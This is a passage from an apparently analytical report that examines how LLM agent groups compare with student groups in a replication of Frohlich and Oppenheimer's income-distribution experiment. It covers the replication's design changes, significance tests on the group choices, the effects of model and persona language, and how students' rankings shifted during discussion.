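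The division by three allowed for three temperature settings: zero, a random draw between 0 and 1, and a random draw between 0 and 1.5. Deck and colleagues correctly present these as increasingly random conditions, but the mix as a whole leans towards predictable output. If the draws are even across each range, the average temperature is about 0.4, and only one in nine is above 1. An 80 percent chance of picking "floor" over "average" at temperature 1 becomes about 97 percent at 0.4. An agent writes a great deal of text before it votes, so the effect on a real vote will not match this calculation exactly. Still, the settings push the agents towards their most likely answer, and the students had no equivalent push.

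Groups of agents run at temperature zero are also less independent of one another than groups of students. When they share the same model, language and role description, they differ mainly in the speaking order, the agents' names and the incomes they happen to draw, so eleven such groups may provide much less information than eleven groups of people.

### The changes most likely to matter

One question in the students' comprehension test listed four distributions, with floors of $10,000, $13,000, $11,000 and $12,000 and averages of $20,000, $16,000, $18,000 and $19,000, respectively. It asked which one a floor constraint of $11,500 would select. The answer is the fourth, which has the higher average of the two with floors above $11,500. Deck and colleagues dropped the test because they consider it redundant when the prompts are well designed. This is the least convincing of their reasons,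 because even when a prompt states the rules clearly, only a question with a right answer shows whether a model can apply them.

The Gemini models would probably have passed a comprehension test. But if some agents misunderstood the principles, their mistakes might well favour the floor constraint, because a name that combines a high average with a guaranteed minimum sounds attractive to anyone who hasn't worked out what the principle selects. Random mistakes would spread the votes more widely. The test would have needed only a few extra prompts per agent, so there was little reason not to run it.

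Students could also ask the experimenter questions. Deck and colleagues did not allow this, because it would have made the system much more complex and they could not guarantee that an AI experimenter would answer correctly. This change is probably minor on its own. With the test also missing, though, only the other agents can correct an agent that misunderstands a principle, and they may run on the same model and share the mistake.

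The ban on new principles could affect the results more. Deck and colleagues give two reasons for it: new principles would greatly expand the range of possible decisions, and none emerged in the original study. The second reason is not quite right for the whole project, since three groups in the production version combined a floor with a range constraint. More importantly, the students' behaviour doesn't show what agents would do with the same freedom. Agents might propose hybrid rules far more often than people, but the ban makes this difference impossible to observe. It also pushes the groups towards the floor constraint, the obvious choice for anyone who wants a compromise, and towards agreement, because there are fewer proposals to split the vote.

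The software also checks whether the agents' floors and ranges are plausible, and returns an error if a figure is unacceptable. The limits it uses matter because the student groups' floors varied widely, and a narrow permitted range would prevent the agents from showing some of that disagreement.

Agents cannot spend money, so Deck and colleagues replaced the payments with the bank balance. The effect of this change on the result is hard to predict. Without real money at stake, an agent lacks the selfish reason to want a floor, which should weaken support for one. But self-protection was not the students' only motive, and an agent playing a student may write about its balance as cautiously as a student would. The balance may also have a separate effect, because the agent receives it with every task and a low figure could constantly remind it of bad luck. Researchers could test whether the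 balance matters by running some groups without one and others with one a thousand times larger. If the votes stayed the same, the balance would have no effect on them and could not be called a substitute for the students' incentive.

After each of the four individual choices, the agents saw what they had earned and what they would have earned under every principle. The students' slips of paper had also listed the payoffs under the other principles for the income class they had drawn. The change is therefore smaller than Deck and colleagues suggest when they call it a substantial expansion, intended to help agents interpret the payoffs consistently.

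Any extra emphasis on forgone payoffs should push agents toward the maximum-average principle more often than away from it. In all four situations, that principle pays more than the maximum floor to anyone who draws the medium or medium-low class, and less to anyone who draws the lowest. In the first situation, someone in the medium class would get $2.80 under the maximum average and $1.90 under the maximum floor. Most agents would therefore learn that the maximum floor pays them less, and the few who draw the lowest class would learn the opposite. If agent groups still favour a floor, the presentation of payoffs is unlikely to be the reason.

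The persona gets less attention than these changes but probably does more to make the agents alike. Participants in the original five-person groups disagreed about redistribution, for example, and those attitudes helped predict how high a floor their group set. Agents that are all given the same description, "a college student", have no such differences unless the model happens to produce them. Giving each agent the age, politics and background of a real participant would match the original experiment more closely, but the researchers would have to decide which characteristics matter.

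Other experiments show that a detail of a prompt can produce what looks like moral reasoning. In a simulation called GovSim, agents share a resource that can run out, such as the fish in a lake. Earlier work had found that agents managed the resource better when their instructions asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. In *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio confirmed the improvement but traced most of it to the numerical guidance in those instructions, and found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. The fairness experiment also contains many numbers, so a change in how the prompts present them could easily look like a change in the agents' principles.

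### Translation hacking

With so many decisions to make, a researcher could keep adjusting them until the agents gave the answer she wanted. Deck and colleagues call this "translation hacking". It resembles p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses of the same data until one produces a statistically significant result. Translation hacking can happen without dishonesty. A researcher may suspect a fault in the prompt and fix it when her agents produce an odd result, but see no reason to check the prompt when they produce the result she expected. After several such fixes, the set-up is biased towards her expectations, even though each fix was reasonable.

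*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much such decisions can matter for "silicon samples", which are sets of answers that language models generate in place of human survey respondents. Cummins used data from 85 people who had completed two psychological questionnaires. He varied only four things: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much information it was given about each person, and whether it answered the questions together or separately. These choices produced 252 set-ups.

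The set-ups differed substantially in how well they ranked the participants, reproduced the spread of their answers and recovered the correlation between the two questionnaires. Those that did well on one measure often did badly on another. Cummins then applied 66 alternative set-ups to a published study that had reported a good match between a model and human survey data. The correlation between the human and the simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have reported a poor match or an excellent one using a set-up they could defend.

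Cummins's figures come from questionnaires, so they do not carry over directly to group discussions, but a group experiment involves more design decisions. If each of Deck and colleagues' 24 explicit translations had one reasonable alternative, there would be almost 17 million possible versions of the experiment. Their sensitivity tests compare model families and persona languages but leave most of the other choices untested.

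Documentation does not prevent translation hacking. A researcher might try 20 set-ups, each with a 10 percent chance of landing close to the human result by luck. The chance that at least one does is 88 percent. She could then publish that one, with a full list of her choices and a sensible reason for each. The list would look the same as if she had made those choices in advance and run the experiment once, because it omits the 19 set-ups she discarded.

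Documentation makes it possible to expose the problem. Deck and colleagues have published their code and all their prompts, so anyone can restore the comprehension test, allow new principles or alter the persona and see whether the votes change. This is much more practical than with people, because another researcher can rerun a whole set of agent groups without recruiting or paying participants. The low cost of rerunning groups also makes hacking easy.

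To avoid tuning the set-up to fit the human answers, the researcher has to limit her choices before she sees the results. She can register the set-up publicly, or run every reasonable combination of a few important choices and report all the results. She can also choose the set-up using one human experiment and then apply it unchanged to another. If she has only tuned it to fit the first set of human answers, it should match the second set noticeably less well.

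Nothing suggests that Deck and colleagues tuned their experiment to match the human results. They report differences from those results as well as similarities. Their method would look less useful if translation choices did not matter, so if they were tempted towards any finding, it was probably that the agents' answers were easy to change.

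## What the agent groups chose, compared with the human groups

Most agent groups chose the floor constraint, as most student groups had. The table compares the 33 agent groups in Deck and colleagues' main run, which used the three Gemini models, with the 34 student groups that did the basic version.

| Outcome | Agent groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 29 (88%) | 23 (68%) |
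| Range constraint | 0 | 2 (6%) |
| Maximum average | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
| Maximum floor | 0 | 1 (3%) |
| No agreement | 3 (9%) | 7 (21%) |
| Total | 33 | 34 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that agents and people prefer the same principle, but that outcomes are "more homogeneous" among agents. They base the second claim on these percentages and on the agents' private rankings, which also converged more than the students' did. They report no significance test for the group choices. The shared preference is well supported, but the difference in homogeneity is much less certain because it depends on which human groups one counts.

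### The shared preference

Thirty-three groups are enough to show which principle these agents favour. The 95 percent interval for the share of agent groups that would choose the floor constraint is 73 to 95 percent. For student groups, it is 51 to 81 percent. Both intervals lie above one half, so the floor constraint is probably the most common choice in both populations, which makes this a modal match.

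That the agents and the students had the same most common choice is a fairly modest result. The experiment offers four principles, so a population that picked its favourite at random would match the students one time in four. The match also counts as only one correct prediction, however many groups produced it. Running another 3,000 agent groups would make the agents' favourite more certain, but it would not test a second prediction.

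The overall distributions in the two columns match less closely. About 20 of every 100 agent groups would need a different outcome for the percentages to match. Some difference is expected by chance, since two samples of this size from the same population would typically differ by about 12 in 100.

### Are the agents more uniform?

"More homogeneous" could mean that agent groups reach agreement more often, or that the groups that do agree choose the same principle more often. The comparison of 88 with 68 percent mixes the two, because a group that never agreed counts as one that did not choose the floor constraint. Of the 11 human groups that did not choose it, seven failed to agree and four chose another principle. Of the four such agent groups, three failed to agree and one chose another principle.

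Fisher's exact test checks whether chance could easily produce a difference between two proportions. Of the 67 groups in the table, 52 chose the floor constraint. If those 52 choices and the 15 other outcomes were randomly assigned to the 33 agent groups and 34 human groups, a split at least as uneven as the real one, in either direction, would occur about 8 percent of the time, which is a p-value of 0.08. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

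The next table shows the test's results for several versions of the comparison. The p-values are new calculations from the published counts; neither Deck and colleagues nor Frohlich and Oppenheimer reported them.

| Comparison | Agents | People | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint, all groups in the basic version | 29 of 33 (88%) | 23 of 34 (68%) | 0.08 |
| No agreement, basic version | 3 of 33 (9%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 0.30 |
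| Floor constraint, without the seven human failures | 29 of 33 (88%) | 23 of 27 (85%) | 1.00 |
| Floor constraint, without failures on either side | 29 of 30 (97%) | 23 of 27 (85%) | 0.18 |
| Floor constraint, against human groups in every version that agreed | 29 of 33 (88%) | 63 of 81 (78%) | 0.30 |
| The same, without failures on either side | 29 of 30 (97%) | 63 of 81 (78%) | 0.02 |
| No agreement, against North American groups that needed unanimity | 3 of 33 (9%) | 0 of 63 (0%) | 0.04 |

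A p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence. A researcher who had predicted in advance that agents would be more uniform could reasonably use a one-sided test, which counts only the splits in that direction and gives a p-value of 0.04.

The seven human failures are a bigger problem for the claim than the p-value. All seven were Polish groups that the experimenters stopped early. If they had been allowed to continue and had all chosen the floor constraint, the human total would have been 30 of 34, or 88 percent, the same as the agents'. If they had divided as the other 13 Polish groups did, about five would have chosen it, and the human figure would have been about 82 percent. So most of the 20-point gap could come from a procedural mistake in Warsaw.

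Leaving out the seven groups nearly closes the gap, with 85 percent for people and 88 percent for agents. But that comparison is a little unfair to Deck and colleagues, because it removes failures only from the human side. With failures removed from both sides, 97 percent of agent groups and 85 percent of human groups chose the floor constraint. This difference could easily be due to chance, since only one agent group and four human groups chose something else.

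The agent groups may even be worse than people at reaching agreement. Three of the 33 agent groups failed to agree, whereas all 63 North American groups that needed unanimity achieved it. The ten-round limit on the agents' discussions may explain the difference, since a divided student group could keep talking. The agents' failure rate is low only compared with that of the Polish groups.

The comparison with the full set of human groups best supports the paper's claim. Across all versions of the experiment, 78 percent of the human groups that agreed chose the floor constraint, compared with 97 percent of the agent groups that agreed. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

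How much this matters depends on whether the variants are similar enough to the agents' task. Of the 18 human groups that agreed on something other than a floor constraint, 14 did variants that the agents never faced. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that these changes made little difference to the choice of principle. If they are right, pooling the versions is reasonable, and the agents do look more uniform than the human groups. But in the basic version, which the agents repeated, all 14 North American groups chose the floor constraint, so no agent population could be more uniform than those groups.

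Deck and colleagues' language comparison adds a little more evidence from 34 further groups with English personas, on similar models. Thirty chose the floor constraint and four failed to agree, almost the same result as in the main run. In the two runs together, 59 of the 60 agent groups that agreed chose the floor constraint. Comparing this with the 23 of 27 human groups that chose it in the basic version gives a p-value of about 0.03. Across both runs, 7 of the 67 agent groups, or about 10 percent, failed to agree.

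These counts suggest that agent groups that reach agreement settle on a narrower range of principles than student groups do. That difference is tentative, because the p-values depend on treating each agent group as independent evidence. The counts are not good evidence that agents reach agreement more easily.

### What 33 groups can show

A small sample can hide a real difference as well as suggest a false one. If the true rates were 88 percent for agents and 68 percent for people, as in the first table, an experiment with 33 agent groups and 34 human groups would find a significant difference only about 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would take roughly 75 groups of each kind.

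With thousands of agent groups, the existing 34 human groups would have been enough to detect a 20-point gap about four times in five. Detecting a gap between 88 and 78 percent as reliably, with equal numbers of human and agent groups, would take more than 200 of each. That is over twice as many human sessions as Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran in their whole project.

The same limits apply to the rarer choices. Three human groups chose the range constraint or the maximum floor, while no agent group in the main run did. This difference has a p-value of about 0.24, so it is only weak evidence that agents never settle on those principles. Testing whether agent groups preserve minority views would require a much larger sample, because such views were so rare among the human groups.

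These calculations also treat the agent groups as independent, but all 165 agents ran on three Google models of the same generation. If Google's training inclines one of these models towards an income floor, it probably inclines the other two the same way, and every group will share that inclination.

Statisticians adjust for such overlap with a "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of groups that share a model and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If eleven groups ran on each model and the correlation was only 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. The 33 groups would then provide about as much information as 16 or 17 independent ones, and the p-value of 0.08 would rise to roughly 0.17.

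Whether this adjustment is needed depends on the claim. Repeated runs are a reasonable sample of what these three Gemini models do with these prompts and temperature settings. But the phrase "more homogeneous than in human groups" suggests a claim about AI agents in general, and the main run used only one family of models. Adding more groups from that family would not fix this. The limitation matters in practice because groups that ran on other companies' models divided quite differently.

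The human groups overlap too, though less, because 20 of the 34 were in Warsaw and had the same five-minute limit. Those 20 almost certainly include all 11 groups that failed to agree or chose another principle. Much of the apparent difference between agents and people is therefore a difference between Gemini agents and hurried students in Warsaw.

### Dollar floors and higher stakes

The comparison leaves out the dollar amount of the floor, on which the students disagreed most, because Deck and colleagues' published results give only the principle. Across all the versions, the students' floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000, with the middle half between $10,000 and $13,000 and a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of $4,759. The agent groups would have been far more uniform than the students if all 29 had named $12,000, but it would be odd to call them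 uniform for picking the same principle if their floors had varied as much as the students' did.

Comparing the dollar amounts of the floors would also be a more sensitive test than counting the principles groups chose. If the floors varied about as much as the students' did, researchers comparing 29 agent floors with 23 human floors would detect a $3,700 difference in the average about four times in five. The average Polish and North American floors differed by more than twice that amount.

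Deck and colleagues ran only the basic version with agents, so their results cannot show whether higher stakes or possible losses affect agents as they affect people. The human figures come from very few groups. In Maryland, the four groups in the basic version that chose a floor set it at $12,125 on average, while six groups in the high-stakes version set it at $9,770. If harsher poverty made people more protective, one would expect the high-stakes floors to be higher. The practice examples in the high-stakes version had lower floors, which may have made a low figure seem normal, but the difference could also be chance. In Manitoba, the average floor was $10,357 when groups stood to gain money and $10,167 when they stood to lose it.

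Repeating these variants with agents would be cheap, but it would be a weak test of whether they respond as people do. The changes had so little clear effect on people that agents could ignore the stakes entirely and still appear to respond in a human way. A condition that strongly changes people's choices would be a better test, such as the slider task in which Teng and colleagues got most participants to choose an equal split by making it worse to be poor.

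### Other tests with language models

Deck and colleagues' study appears to be the only published attempt to repeat Frohlich and Oppenheimer's group experiment with AI agents. Nobody seems to have independently confirmed its counts or published a run with models released in 2026. Two runs with almost identical results show that the outcome is stable for the Gemini 2.5 models, which date from 2025, but they are weak evidence of what later models would choose. Deck and colleagues themselves describe findings about agents as snapshots that may change when developers update or replace a model.

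The closest related work uses surveys. *Fairness Behind the Veil* (Dong, Ma and colleagues) gave four open-source models structured questions inspired by the veil of ignorance, with scenarios about income distribution, social mobility and migration. Microsoft's Phi4 tended towards equality, while Google's gemma3 favoured utilitarian or risk-tolerant outcomes, which are closer to Harsanyi's position than to Rawls's.

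The surveys involved no group discussion or unanimous vote, so their results are not directly comparable with the 29 groups out of 33. Still, they are a reason not to expect every model to produce that figure. Gemma3 leaned towards risk in the surveys, while nearly all the groups of Gemini models, which come from the same company, chose a guaranteed minimum. The models may differ, or the format may explain the contrast, since the group experiment offers a named compromise between a high average and a safe minimum, and a survey scenario may not. Running gemma3 and phi4 through Deck and colleagues' published code would help to separate these explanations.

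## How the model and the language change the choice

When Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from other companies, the agents no longer supported the floor constraint almost uniformly. With three Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose the maximum floor, which only one of the 34 human groups and none of the Gemini groups had chosen. Changing the personas' language to Spanish rarely led groups to choose a principle other than the floor constraint, but nearly half of those groups failed to agree on any principle.

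| Groups | Floor constraint | Maximum floor | Maximum average | Range constraint | No agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, basic version | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| Gemini models (main run) | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Other American models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| English personas | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Mandarin personas | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
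| Spanish personas | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

The Chinese set has one DeepSeek, one GLM and one Qwen model. The other American set has one OpenAI model and two Grok models from xAI. The language runs used models similar to those in the main run. Deck and colleagues call the influence of model and language significant but publish only the counts, so the p-values below were calculated for this report.

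The Chinese models' result is the clearest difference between agents and people in the study. Of their 33 groups, 14 chose the maximum floor, compared with 1 of 34 human groups. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. The time limit in Warsaw doesn't affect this comparison, because only one of the 81 human groups that agreed in any version chose the maximum floor. The floor constraint was still the Chinese models' most common choice, as it was for people, but only by 15 groups to 14, so a different choice by one group could have ended that match. How much the resulting societies would differ depends on the dollar amounts of the floors, which are unpublished.

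The other American models produced a mix of outcomes much like the human one. Among their groups, 64 percent chose the floor constraint and 18 percent failed to agree, compared with 68 percent and 21 percent of human groups. About 12 of every 100 groups would need a different outcome for the two distributions to match, which is roughly the difference expected between two samples from the same population. If Deck and colleagues had used these models for their main run, they would have had little reason to call agents more homogeneous than people. Some of this resemblance must be coincidence, because the agents did not face the five-minute limit that caused the human groups' failures to agree.

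In the language runs, 12 percent of English groups, 18 percent of Mandarin groups and 44 percent of Spanish groups failed to agree. The gap between English and Mandarin could easily be chance, while the gap between English and Spanish has a p-value of about 0.006. But 17 of the 19 Spanish groups that agreed chose the floor constraint. The disagreement seems to have begun before the discussion, since the agents with Spanish personas already differed more in their first private rankings. A clumsy translation of one principle's name could cause that. The software might also have rejected more of the Spanish votes as invalid, and transcripts of the 15 failed groups would show whether it did.

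### Chinese models and Chinese values

The counts are poor evidence that a model's country of origin explains its groups' choices, although Deck and colleagues label their two additional sets of models the Chinese and U.S. "LLM ecosystem". The Gemini models are also American, but 29 of their 33 groups chose the floor constraint, compared with 21 of 33 for the other American models (p ≈ 0.04). Companies in the same country may therefore produce models that choose quite differently.

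Each set also mixes models that have little in common. Qwen3-Omni has about 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while DeepSeek-V3.2 has more than 600 billion. xAI designed Grok Code Fast 1 for programming. If each model ran 11 groups, a single Chinese model could account for 11 of the 14 votes for the maximum floor. Chinese models have behaved differently from one another in other experiments. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek model contributed more than people did and a Qwen model contributed less.

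The number of groups makes the comparison between Chinese and American models look stronger than it is. The strength of a claim about Chinese models in general depends on how many developers were tested, and there are only three on each side (DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba against Google, OpenAI and xAI). Even if every Chinese developer's models chose the maximum floor more often than every American developer's, a separation that complete would arise by chance one time in ten, counting both directions, because there are only 20 ways to split six developers into two sets of three.

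Studies with more models make national origin a less likely explanation. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires about moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Chinese origin made no detectable difference to this tilt on one questionnaire and reduced it by about a tenth on the other. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) likewise places DeepSeek's models furthest from China on a set of cultural measures, and one of those models closest to the United States.

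The evidence on budgets is similar. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided social spending for Spain and Germany. All four showed the same bias, which the paper attributes to how much the public discusses housing and youth unemployment compared with pensions and health care. "Chinese values" is therefore a weak guess at why 14 groups chose the maximum floor. But none of these studies used a veil of ignorance, so a real national difference in that task remains possible.

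### A design that would separate the causes

To find the cause, researchers would have to vary country, developer, size and language independently. They would need at least four developers from each country, because two sets of four would separate perfectly by chance only about 3 percent of the time. Each developer could supply a small and a large model, making 16 models in all. If the instructions were independently translated twice into each of three languages, and each model ran ten groups per translation, the experiment would need 960 groups. That is about five times the 201 that Deck and colleagues ran, but still feasible because the participants are software.

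Every group should run on a single model at a fixed temperature, and the results should list each model separately. The comprehension test would also need to be reinstated.

The duplicate translations matter because a change of language usually also changes the wording. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), agents cooperated at different rates in different languages, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts also stated the objective differently, so the paper draws no conclusion about language or culture. English should have two versions as well. If two English wordings of the booklet produced results as different as those in English and Spanish, wording could be enough to explain the Spanish result.

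It would also help to separate the effect of the language an agent reads from that of the language it writes in. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, did this with moral dilemmas in English and Chinese, for instance giving a model an English dilemma and telling it to reason in Chinese. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation in judgments as the language of the dilemma. The fairness experiment could do the same by having agents read the booklet in English and discuss it in Spanish, or the reverse.

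### Whether a language brings answers closer to its speakers

If Spanish personas made agents answer more like Spanish speakers, the high failure rate might predict a similar rate among Spanish-speaking students. The human baseline has no sessions in Spanish or Mandarin to test this against. Research on other moral questions suggests that changing the language does little to make a model's answers more like those of the people who speak it.

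Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, asked 13 models to judge whether actions were permissible in six languages. One set of dilemmas came with judgments from speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those judgments, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores are hard to compare, because each language has its own human judgments and some may be harder to predict. For a better test, the researchers translated one set of Chinese dilemmas into the other languages and compared the models' answers with those of Chinese annotators. The models matched the annotators best in Russian, and slightly better in English than in Chinese. There is no reason to expect Russian to bring out Chinese values, so the language must be affecting the answers in some other way.

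Haslett and colleagues found that matching the survey's language to the respondents' nationality made the models' answers slightly more similar to theirs, by 0.04 on a measure where the tilt towards Americans was about 0.30. Giving the model a Chinese or American identity had an effect of about the same size. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), telling models in English which country's culture to adopt brought them 18.7 percent closer to the people of that country, while the same instruction in Chinese brought them only 4.9 percent closer. English instructions may therefore work better even when the aim is to get answers like those of Chinese people.

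Results in Spanish are also harder to interpret because so many countries use the language. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) suggests that Spanish prompts may elicit an average of opinions across the Spanish-speaking world. The phrase "a college student" in Spanish could refer to someone in Madrid, Bogotá or Los Angeles. Deck and colleagues also cite work by Yan Leng in which Spanish and French prompts brought models' loss aversion closer to people's than English and Chinese prompts did. The fairness runs also separated Spanish from English and Chinese, a grouping that is hard to explain by cultural distance.

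### Models and personas in other fairness tasks

The survey by Dong and colleagues also found large differences between models, though its labels make some of them look larger than they are. Behind a veil of ignorance, each model chose among four societies, each with two income levels, and would receive one of that society's two incomes at random.

| Society | High income | Low income | Average |
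|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $35,000 | $42,500 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The averages assume an equal chance of either income. Phi4 consistently chose D, the equal society. Gemma3 and qwen3 favoured B or C, and all four models avoided A. The label "utilitarian" fits gemma3 poorly, because a model that maximised average income would have chosen A. Gemma3 gave up at least $10,000 of average income to protect the low earner, much as the Gemini groups did when they chose a floor. C is the best of the four societies for someone with the cautious utility function used earlier.

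A second survey added the chance of moving from the low to the high income. Phi4 chose the equal society with high mobility all 100 times. Mobility has no effect when everyone earns $40,000, so phi4 was consistently choosing between options that differed only in name. Deepseek-r1 now chose society A in 33 of 100 answers, always with moderate or high mobility. The survey had no matching human answers, so it can show that the models differ but not which is more like people.

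The largest test of personas is an older study, *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024). It had ten models play the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to another. Each model played 10,000 times with randomly assembled personas that specified details such as age, sex, income and personality type. In human experiments, about 36 percent of people give nothing, 17 percent give half and 5 percent give everything, with the rest spread between. The models mostly gave either nothing or half.

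Ma also tested response match by checking whether 14 features of the persona and the game changed the models' generosity as they change people's. Human studies agree on the direction of the effect for only 12 of them. Llama 3.1 405B moved in the human direction on ten of these, and GPT-4o on two. GPT-4o's low score may not be a defect because, as Ma points out, developers try to remove stereotypes from their models, and a model that gave the same amount whether its persona was a man or a woman would lose a point here. Still, Ma's conclusion that a human-like identity does not by itself produce human-like behaviour is directly relevant to Deck and colleagues' agents, whose only identity was that of a college student.

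One of Ma's smaller results supports keeping the comprehension test. Qwen2.5-7B put nearly all of its answers in the required format, but only about 5 percent of them were arithmetically consistent. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, much weaker than those in the fairness experiment, but its result shows that correctly formatted answers don't prove that a model understands the payoffs.

Newer models differ as much. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models with people and found four consistently more generous, two consistently less generous, and four that changed with the amount of money. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most models offered close to half in the dictator game, while Gemma 3 offered nothing. Detailed personas changed the offers less than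 rewording the task did. Some models' offers also depended heavily on their role. Mistral Small 3.1 offered almost nothing when it advised the player with the money, but around 44 percent when it played that role in a game described in the third person. Deck and colleagues' agents took part in the experiment themselves, so agents advising a group of students might well have chosen differently.

### Whether agents have a stable view of fairness

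These results make it doubtful that AI agents have a single view of fairness. Replacing the models raised the number of groups supporting the maximum floor from none of 33 to 14, with the same instructions and principles. Deck and colleagues would have reached a different finding about what agents consider fair if they had used another supplier's models.

People's answers depend on the circumstances too. White students in a study by Michelbach and colleagues accepted more inequality when the instructions attributed income to effort and ability, and in bargaining experiments people's offers depend partly on whether the other player knows their identity. The effort result differs from an effect of language, because many people would give effort as a reason for unequal incomes, and a person who responds to it may be applying one view consistently. The language of a persona gives no reason to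 prefer or reject an income floor.

The reply is more convincing for differences between models. Among the groups that reached agreement, 97 percent of those on Gemini models chose the floor constraint, against 52 percent of those on Chinese models. Human groups also differed. In the basic human version, the figures were 100 percent for North American groups and 69 percent for Polish ones, although the time limit may explain some of that gap. Nobody concludes from this disagreement that people have no views on fairness. The differences between models are evidence against a single view shared by all agents, but each model could still have its own.

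Within the Gemini family, the choice of principle was fairly steady. Among the groups that agreed, 100 percent chose the floor constraint with English personas, 96 percent with Mandarin ones and 89 percent with Spanish ones. In variants of the human experiment, the figure ranged from 67 to 85 percent, though those variants changed the stakes or the task and not just the language. The biggest change in Spanish was in the agents' ability to reach a decision.

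Other experiments also find regularities within a task. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) studied offers and responses in the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. Models behaved differently from one another, but their behaviour could be predicted from the amount of money and whether the opponent was a person or an AI. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models put justice ahead of three other principles of medical ethics, and mostly took it to mean equal shares. Yet no group in Deck and colleagues' three model comparisons chose the range constraint, the only principle that limits inequality itself. Models can be consistent about medical resources and about incomes without applying the same idea of fairness to both.

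A persona also does not entirely replace the preferences a model would otherwise have. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple predictor of a model's preferences on its internal activity while it answered as its usual assistant. The predictor also worked, to some extent, when the model adopted other personas, although its preferences changed with the persona. An agent playing a college student may therefore be voting partly as the assistant its developer trained. This would help explain why switching to another developer's model changed the choice of principle much more than translating the student's description did.

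## How agents and people reach agreement in discussion

Five agents that run on the same model may agree before any of them has spoken because they share the same training, while five students rarely do. A unanimous vote looks the same either way, so researchers have to compare what members thought before and after the discussion to find out how each group reached it.

### Three routes to a unanimous vote

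Members of a group may agree because they shared a view from the start. They may also change their minds because somebody gives them a good reason. Or they may conform, which means moving towards a view because others hold it.

Private rankings taken before the discussion show whether the members already agreed. Rankings taken afterwards show whether anyone compromised by voting for a principle she still didn't prefer. Persuasion and conformity are harder to tell apart because both can change a private ranking. A persuaded person should respond to a good argument even if only one member makes it, while a conformist responds to the number of people on each side, even if they give no reasons. To separate the two, an experimenter could show some participants only a tally of the others' preferences and others only the arguments, without saying how many people accept them. Neither the student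 experiments nor the agent version included such a test.

### How the students' rankings changed

In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, 76 student groups had to reach unanimity and did. Only five of them began the session with every member ranking the same principle first, which is about what chance would produce. If 57 percent of students favour the floor constraint and groups of five form at random, all five members will favour it in about 6 percent of groups, or four or five of the 76.

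The next table shows how students' rankings of the principles changed between the end of the individual choices and the end of the group decision. To count the lower places as well as the first, Frohlich and Oppenheimer gave a principle 30 points each time a student ranked it first, 20 for second, 10 for third and none for last. A principle that every student ranked first would average 30, and random rankings would give every principle an average of 15.

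| Principle | First places before | First places after | Mean score before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 236 | 287 | 24.18 | 25.95 |
| Maximum average | 105 | 77 | 16.44 | 15.97 |
| Range constraint | 39 | 28 | 11.34 | 10.59 |
| Maximum floor | 29 | 17 | 8.21 | 7.47 |

The floor constraint gained 1.77 points, equivalent to about 18 in every 100 students moving it up one place. The other three principles all lost points, though the maximum average's loss was small enough that chance could explain it. The first-place counts cover 409 students from all the versions in which groups chose a principle, not only the basic one.

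Between the first ranking and the start of the discussion, 29 percent of students also switched their first choice, with almost no net effect on support for the floor constraint, which gained 45 supporters and lost 44. During the group phase, slightly fewer students switched (23 percent), but the floor constraint gained 65 supporters and lost only 14. The discussion thus moved students toward the floor constraint without making them more likely to switch.

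The ten groups on which the experimenters imposed a floor provide a rough control. Ten of the 50 students in those groups switched their first choice, and the floor constraint gained four supporters and lost four. Announcing a principle evidently wasn't enough to make students like it more. But those eight students are very few to compare with the 79 who moved to or from the floor constraint in the other groups. The control also cannot separate persuasion from conformity, because its students heard no arguments and saw nobody else agree.

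Frohlich and Oppenheimer also point out that the discussion made students surer of their rankings. On the five-point scale, 100 students became more confident and 32 less so. They take this to mean that the students had thought the matter through. It could equally reflect conformity, since most people feel surer of an opinion after four others have endorsed it.

The members' earlier preferences still mattered a good deal. Before the discussion, groups that later chose the maximum average gave it a mean score of 22.25, compared with 16.31 in groups that later chose the floor constraint. Only the groups that chose the maximum average had scored it above the floor constraint. A statistical model based on the members' scores for these two principles predicted the groups' choices far better than chance.

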